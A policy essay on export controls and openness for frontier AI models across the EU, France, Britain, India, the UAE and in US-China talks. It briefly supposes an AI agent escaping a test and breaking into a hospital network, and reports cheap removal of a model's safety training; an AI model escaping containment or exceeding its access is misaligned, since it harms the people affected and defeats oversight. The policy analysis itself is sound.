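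National governments have the broadest power. Article 9 of the regulation lets any member state ban the export of an unlisted dual-use item, or require a licence for it, for reasons of public security or human rights. Ireland wrote this power into its *Control of Exports Act 2023*, which lets officials direct a single exporter to apply for a licence, much as the US Commerce Department did with its letter to Anthropic. The Act also lets a minister require a licence for an item by general order. Unlike with the American letter, a member state must give the Commission precise reasons for any measure under Article 9, and the Commission publishes the measure.

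There is no public sign that any EU government has used these powers on a frontier model. But every member state could use them, so the EU fits the reserved-power version of the claim even though it has no frontier developer.

### France, Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates

Few countries outside the United States and China make notable AI models. According to National Law Review, Stanford's AI Index counted 59 from American organisations in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones, and no more than eight from any other country.

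**France.** Mistral released a preview of its Large 4 model in October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that it scored 38 on the general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while five Chinese open models scored between 39 and 46. Large 4 is much closer to the frontier in cybersecurity. It scored 82 per cent, which Mistral calls the highest score of any model, on a test that requires reproducing and then repairing a real software flaw. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0 and 1 per cent, but only because they refused the tasks.

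Mistral Large 4 could lose the AI Act's open-source exemption if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The model uses about 50 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual rule of thumb, it would have crossed that threshold if Mistral trained it on more than about 33 trillion tokens.

The French government has supported openness in general terms. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, a declaration with 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public, though Özcan and colleagues point out that it did not address the particular problems of advanced models. President Emmanuel Macron sounded more cautious in June 2026, when he called for better regulation of frontier models to keep them from "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes" (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). France has not yet had to choose between these positions, but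 it is hard to see how it could keep frontier models from such regimes and also publish a frontier model's weights.

**Britain.** Google DeepMind began in London, but its best models belong to an American company. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a group of British firms is using Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, to build an open-weight national model due in late 2026. Isambard-AI uses about 5 megawatts of power. A single cluster for training frontier models uses 25 to 35 times as much, so the British model is unlikely to come close to the best models.

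Britain did not sign the Paris declaration, and Özcan and colleagues found that it had no law specifically on open weights. It kept a version of the EU's catch-all clause when it left the Union. The government has funded openness by providing the computer for the national model, and it has also funded the testing of other people's models through its AI Security Institute.

India's government supports Sarvam, a family of models trained on Indian languages for uses such as health and education. Woodward and Rogoyski say the aim is to be useful in India rather than to match frontier models. India belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and so already controls many dual-use exports. Silicon Canals reported that at the G7 summit in June 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said democratic nations must have unfettered access to the top models to protect critical infrastructure. He was demanding access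 to other countries' models and did not commit India to sharing its own.

**The United Arab Emirates.** The UAE has spent the most, reportedly putting about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has published the weights of its Falcon models, and another of its models, K2 Think, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. It has also agreed with the United States to build a campus of AI data centres that would use 5 gigawatts, a thousand times as much power as Isambard-AI. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The UAE's freedom to publish models therefore depends partly on the United States, which controls its supply of chips, and partly on Alibaba continuing to release models that others can build on.

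None of the four has a model at the frontier of general ability, so none can yet be a counterexample to the claim. They are still useful for judging whether a permissive policy would last.

### Whether openness would survive success

The suspicion that China permits open releases only because it is behind applies even more to these four countries, which are further behind. If a French company built the world's best model next year, the French government would have an advantage to protect, and its armed forces might want to use the model before anyone else's did. Officials would also have to answer for any attack the model made possible. On this view, today's policies are poor evidence of what these governments would do if their own companies led.

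The Netherlands offers some support for this view. It is a trading nation with no frontier AI model, but its company ASML leads the world in machines for printing advanced chips. In 2023 the Dutch government used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation to require export licences for some of these machines. It was under strong American pressure, so the case does not show what it would have done without it. The AI Act also offers some support, because European lawmakers decided to give open models fewer exemptions as they became more powerful, before any European company had taken the lead.

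The opposing argument is that a country without a leading developer gains the most from openness. Its hospitals and banks can run foreign open models that no other government can switch off, and it can adapt them to its own languages for a few million dollars each. Özcan and colleagues cite a study's estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent to national economies worldwide in the long run, although the estimate covers software in general, not just AI models.

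Most of these gains come from other countries' releases, so a government could keep them while restricting its own company's best model. The argument is more persuasive for the developer. A French company that reached the frontier would probably still have fewer data centres and customers than its American rivals. Like Moonshot AI now, it could publish the weights so that other firms served the customers it could not, and it would still have this reason to publish after taking the lead.

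Before the planned release of Mistral Large 4's weights, security companies, vetted partners and state institutions were testing a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. If French officials knew the results and allowed the release of an equally capable version, that would suggest they value openness even when a French model is among the best. The evidence would be modest, though, because the release would give attackers little that they lacked. An open Chinese model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, had already scored 79 per cent on a test on which Large 4 scored 82.

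A better test would be a model with a dangerous ability that no other open model has. If the developer's government knew about the ability, allowed the release and kept the policy after a serious attack, that would be much stronger evidence that its openness will last. A sudden licence requirement for the first such model would suggest that the government had allowed open release only while it carried little risk.

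### Spyware and the search for a haven

If all the leading countries restricted their models, a smaller state could invite developers to move there and publish freely. The spyware trade shows how this might happen. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed through the Wassenaar Arrangement to control spyware exports, but some countries never joined and others enforced the rules loosely.

Atlantic Council researchers mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that companies systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid restrictions in a single country. For example, the Israeli company QuaDream used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers when Israel's export controls restricted it. Investors' money also crossed borders, which made it hard to tell who owned a company.

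The Israeli case supports both sides of the argument about havens. Israel had a strong spyware industry and still restricted it, as the claim would predict, but the restriction did not stop QuaDream from selling abroad. A gap in enforcement does not prove that a government has decided to allow sales, because officials may not know what a local subsidiary is selling. A government would be a true haven only if it knew about the sales and chose not to act.

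Some AI customers already use foreign subsidiaries in a similar way. The Atlantic Council cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely links to the Chinese military, but that list restricts the Pentagon's purchases and did not make these sales illegal. A Chinese company can therefore access an American model through a Singaporean subsidiary without any developer moving there.

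Moving the development of a frontier model to another country would be much harder than moving a spyware company, which can take its programmers and code with it fairly easily. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a typical cluster for training a frontier model has 100,000 chips, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. Power and cooling equipment can take years to install. Even Mistral, which trains in its own European data centres, used 3,800 Nvidia chips for Large 4.

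The United States could use chip exports to put pressure on a haven. When it eased the sale of some advanced chips to China in January 2026, it required cloud companies receiving them to promise not to transfer model weights trained on the chips, National Law Review reports. It could try to impose the same condition elsewhere. A haven could break its promise and publish the weights anyway, but it might not get the next generation of chips. That threat would be serious because AI chips become outdated quickly.

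A government that builds new data centres still depends on other countries if foreign companies supply most of what goes into them. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The UAE has the money and electricity to be a haven for unrestricted frontier models, but it has already accepted American conditions to get its chips.

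A haven that only hosted copies of models would be much cheaper. Running Kimi K3 takes dozens of chips rather than 100,000, and K3.1 Pro also runs on Huawei chips. A state that ignored foreign restrictions could therefore host an open model that other countries had banned, perhaps without American hardware, but only after someone had published or stolen the weights. It would weaken other countries' restrictions without producing new frontier models.

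### After the June shut-off

Most governments depend on frontier models that another government can cut off, which is a more immediate problem for them than whether to publish one. The June 2026 order against Anthropic demonstrated this just before the G7 leaders met in France. Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, National Law Review reports. He said nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026).

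Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reports. He and Modi wanted access for democracies, and the G7 discussed a scheme under which trusted countries or companies could use the American models for cyber defence. Giving the leaders what they wanted would have extended access to more countries but still excluded authoritarian states, so even the governments that complained most were not asking for unrestricted export.

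France also promised more money for its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. Woodward and Rogoyski's cost estimates show how much the main alternatives differ:

| Option | Approximate cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate guaranteed access to closed models | Mainly political concessions | The other government may break its promise |
| Run open or licensed models on domestic computers | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | New models may not be available |
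| Adapt an open model to national needs | Less than $10 million per model | The country still needs someone else's model |
| Build a data centre with 100,000 chips | $3 billion to $5 billion | The chips are imported |
| Build a one-gigawatt data centre | About $40 billion | The chips soon become outdated |

Negotiation is the only option that could secure access to the best closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend asking for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and a remedy if access ends. Some countries have something to offer in return, such as Dutch chip-making machines or Taiwanese chip factories. But a guarantee may be least reliable in a security crisis, when it matters most, because the producer state would be tempted to break it.

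Local hosting is cheaper and more dependable. A government can store the weights of several open models, keep enough chips to run them, and regularly practise switching essential services to them. It should hold the weights itself, because a foreign hosting company could also lose permission to serve it. If every developer then stopped publishing, the country would keep its existing models but get no newer ones. This would matter most in cyber defence, where attackers might be using better models.

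Countries that want to train their own models can share the cost. The EU hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, partly to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. One American data centre, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000 chips. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

Governments that pool their resources could still build a useful model. About every eight months, better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so matching a year-old model takes roughly a third of the computing power used for the original. Such a model may be good enough to review code or sort security alerts. Matching the newest models, however, is getting more expensive, and a single training run for one of them is likely to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

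## What national controls mean for international agreements

President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and afterwards announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had issued new limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed them. The two producer states are therefore restricting each other while they negotiate. If both already restrict frontier models to some degree, agreeing on common restrictions may be a short step, depending on why they restrict them.

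### From national controls to an agreement

The argument that national controls make an international agreement possible has four steps:

- The United States and China both have export control laws and officials to apply them, so neither would have to build a system from nothing.
- They fear some of the same dangers, such as AI-run attacks on hospitals and power grids.
- A country that restricts its companies alone loses customers to the other, so each has a reason to want the other to restrict too.
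- Each could check some of what the other did, because anyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights.

The weak step in the argument is its claim about whether each government wants the other to restrict models. Suppose both governments restrict models that can break into hospital networks, because they fear criminals will use them. A criminal can use either country's model, so an American restriction achieves little if a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one. Each government then wants the other to restrict, and an agreement helps both.

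Now suppose that each government restricts its models to stay ahead of the other. Washington would be pleased if a Chinese company published its best model, because American engineers could study it, and Beijing would feel the same about an American model. Each government would most like to keep its own models closed while the other gives its models away, so they have nothing to agree on. An outside observer would see two governments restricting their models in both cases.

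Trump has been open about wanting to stay ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after the September summit in Washington, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent tied the American lead to security, calling it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, and an agreement that fixed each country's access at today's level would be such a measure.

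Both governments also appear to fear misuse by anyone. China's draft would ban exports of some cyberattack tools to every country, and the American review tests a model's hacking ability regardless of who its customers are.

Rivals can also cooperate to keep dangerous technology from other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union were still competing to build more nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but both joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports, because neither wanted other countries to get the bomb. The United States and China might similarly agree to keep the most dangerous hacking abilities from everyone else. That would be harder because Chinese companies win users by publishing their models, whereas neither superpower had a commercial reason to share bomb designs.

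### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the existing body best suited to such an agreement. Thirty-three states set it up in 1996, and it now has 42 members. Members keep a common list of military items and another of dual-use items. Experts discuss changes during the year, and the members adopt a change only if all of them agree. Each government then writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence. If one member refuses a sale and another approves essentially the same sale within three years, the second must tell the others but can still go ahead.

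China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so any rule adopted there would not bind one of the two producer states. Russia is a member and can block any addition to its control list. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several other countries avoided a Russian veto by adopting very similar national controls on quantum computers. They could do the same for AI models, but those controls would not bind China either.

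The lists are also poorly suited to AI models. According to SIPRI, they control technology only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. A missile engineer might find a general-purpose model very useful, but it would be hard to show that the missile required it. Members also interpret terms such as "specially designed" differently, so a company might need a licence in one country but not in another. Enforcement is difficult too, because a file sent over the internet doesn't go through customs, and officials may need digital forensics to prove that anyone sent it.

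SIPRI suggests adding entries for particular sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition. This could work well for a specialised product, but less well for a frontier model, which may be able to do the same task along with thousands of harmless ones. Even if the members listed model weights, Kimi K3 would remain uncontrolled unless they also changed the exemption for software in the public domain.

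### The trouble with intrusion software

In December 2013 the members tried to control hacking tools, mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to take data or make a program follow outside instructions. The new rules covered the systems used to create, deliver and control this software, and the technology for developing it. They left out the software itself because a traveller with an infected phone might otherwise have needed a licence.

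That last item alarmed security researchers. A researcher in Texas who finds a flaw in a German company's software would normally send the company a description of the flaw and a short program proving that an attack works. That material could count as technology for developing intrusion software. In May 2015, BIS proposed to apply the entry and require a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because it found the rules too hard to comply with.

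BIS dropped its proposal, and the United States renegotiated the entry with the other members. In December 2017 they exempted information that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks. BIS applied the entry in March 2022, more than eight years after the members had first agreed on it. That is longer than the seven years between OpenAI's release of GPT-2 and Anthropic's release of Fable 5.

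An entry for AI models that can write exploits would raise the same problem on a larger scale. The 2017 exemption depends on a person's purpose, and a developer usually can't tell from a prompt whether the user wants to repair a program or break into it.

### Common thresholds and licences

The two producer states could instead negotiate directly over which models are dangerous enough to control, and each could then license its own companies. The repealed American control and China's draft both use the same figure, 10^26 operations. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a useful first step, because governments can't license models by ability unless they can measure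 it.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme. Independent evaluators would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the field it is used in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating on any of these would decide its tier. For example, a model offered for use in schools would go into the top tier if it could attack computer networks. Only vetted organisations could use models in that tier, and nobody could publish their weights. An international body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, would set the criteria.

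The comparison with the IETF is weak. Companies follow its standards voluntarily because devices that don't meet them can't communicate with the rest of the internet. A company that ignored an access tier would suffer no such penalty and might gain customers, so governments would have to enforce the tiers.

For an agreement to work, the United States and China would also have to trust each other's tests. The American tests of hacking ability are classified, and sharing them could show Chinese intelligence which methods of attack the NSA considers most important. If each country used its own secret tests, neither could confirm that the other was applying the agreed threshold. It would also be hard for either country to detect a model that the other had secretly trained for its armed forces.

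### Different versions for different countries

A producer state could also offer each country a different version of the same model. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the United States will move toward this, with broad access to ordinary models and selective access to the best ones. American companies could then keep the foreign income that pays for their next models, while their most dangerous systems stayed under control.

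Arms sales offer a precedent for giving countries different levels of access. Congress banned exports of the F-22 fighter, but many allies could buy the F-35. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 also sorted countries into groups, but it did not apply those groups to online access to models.

Imagine an American company that finishes a closed model in January. The model is excellent at finding and exploiting software flaws. The United States agrees on terms with Japan and Brazil but not with China:

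| | Japan | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version, with filters against hacking | From February | From April | Not available |
| Version for vetted defenders, without those filters | From February | Not available | Not available |
| Records of use | The company reports serious abuse | The company keeps full records for inspection | None |
| Notice before access ends | 90 days, except in an emergency | 30 days | None |

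From February, a bank in Tokyo could use the unfiltered version to attack copies of its own payment system and find the weak points. Its branch in São Paulo might run the same payment system but would have to wait until April, and would then get a version that refused to write the attacks. The governments would need to decide whether access depended on the employer's nationality or the user's location. A rule based on the employer's nationality would help the branch but might exclude a Chinese-owned factory in Brazil from the public version that its neighbours used.

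Suppose that in July a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Banks and criminals in all three countries can then download it and remove its safeguards. Japanese defenders have had a five-month head start, while Brazilian defenders have had none. Differences in access would then matter much less, and Brazil would have good reason to rely on the Chinese model next time.

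Allies might also doubt that they were getting what the agreement promised. A fighter aircraft changes little after delivery, as Chicago Policy Review points out, but a company can change a hosted model at any time. The Japanese bank could run its own monthly tests, but it might struggle to tell a deliberate restriction from an ordinary update that made the model worse at some tasks.

### Guaranteed access in return for safeguards

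Allies could ask for a treaty that makes their access harder to withdraw. Chicago Policy Review proposes that the United States tell allies what determines their level of access, when it can restrict that access, and what protects them against a sudden cut-off. In return, allies would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit onward transfers. The United States could still cut off access, but only in an emergency.

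The bargain resembles the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. A hosted AI model is easier to supervise than nuclear material in one respect, because the developer can record every request. But an ally's cyber defenders would then have to reveal their networks' weaknesses to an American company.

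Washington would also be promising allies access to models that private companies own. Export control law lets it stop Anthropic from serving a Danish hospital, but doesn't let it make Anthropic serve one. A reliable guarantee would therefore need contracts with the developers or a new law requiring them to supply allies.

A treaty of this kind would do little to stop misuse by people outside it, because it would cover American models and friendly countries while Chinese companies could keep publishing weights for everyone. But if it made allies less likely to turn to Chinese models, Washington would keep more influence over how those allies used AI.

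### What governments have agreed so far

The main talks among governments have not yet produced a public commitment to restrict, or to permit, the release or export of frontier models.

At the September summit, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other.

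In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report such incidents. Suppose an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a hospital network in Shanghai. Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that it was an accident, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but nothing announced so far would oblige Washington to withdraw the model. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

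Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. The two countries had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both promises concern how armed forces use AI and would allow either country to publish or sell any model. During the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so his joint guardrails are more likely to be a narrow deal between two governments than the start of a worldwide system.

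On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to be agreed when Britain hosts the G20 group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The last includes keeping AI away from "bad actors", which comes closest to a limit on access, but the government did not explain how countries would do this. Independent checks could become a condition of release if they had to happen before launch and failure could stop it.

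The summit is set for 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham conceded the world could not wait that long to act. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month.

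G20 members also want different things from a compact. In September, Burnham said global standards should guarantee countries the access they need to prepare for AI's risks, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). A year earlier, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for a global compact with strict bans on the use of AI for crime and terrorism. But he also said technology should follow open-source models, not exclusive ones, according to The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*. India might therefore accept a ban on harmful uses but reject a limit on publishing weights.

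China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi said in 2025 that it could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Beijing has offered easier licensing for some projects among the organization's members, which would loosen controls and is the most specific promise about exports in any of these initiatives.

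G7 talks in June about access for trusted countries did not produce a public treaty. The G7's 2023 code of conduct encourages developers to test advanced models before release, but it is voluntary and sets no export rules. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI among governments. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can forbid or license a release.

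### If controls are too tight or too loose

People who oppose tight controls think that other countries will choose another supplier. Mark Jamison argues in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that suppliers that emerge because of export restrictions tend to stay. A popular AI model also attracts feedback, expertise and compatible software, so each lost customer helps a competitor improve. Jamison would still deny advanced abilities to hostile governments but keep serving everyone else.

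Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* similarly argues that stopping American companies from publishing weights would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year, and developers have made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The article concedes that downloads do not show how many businesses use a model. But a government whose schools and hospitals already ran on Chinese models would have little reason to join an American-led agreement that restricted those models.

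When Jamison wrote in July, Beijing seemed likely to withhold its best models and leave the market to American companies. The October draft, with its automatic licences for open releases, suggests that competition for foreign users will continue. That makes the commercial cost of tight American controls higher than he assumed.

Supporters of tighter controls reply that no agreement can work while companies publish frontier weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Toh and Jain add that a safety test of the original model reveals little about modified versions. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 70B model for less than $200. If twenty countries agreed to keep such models closed and one allowed a company to publish an equivalent, criminals in all twenty-one could use it. The twenty would have given up sales and open research for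 little protection.

Toh and Jain would still let people download weaker models for teaching and some research, and Jamison accepts some restrictions on military abilities. So all three might accept a narrow agreement under which no country lets a company publish weights that would make attackers more capable than the best existing models do. Moonshot AI says it already follows a similar rule for hacking. Beijing would lose little by accepting the agreement while Chinese models are behind, but Washington would have to change its policy, because its review of frontier models exempts open weights.
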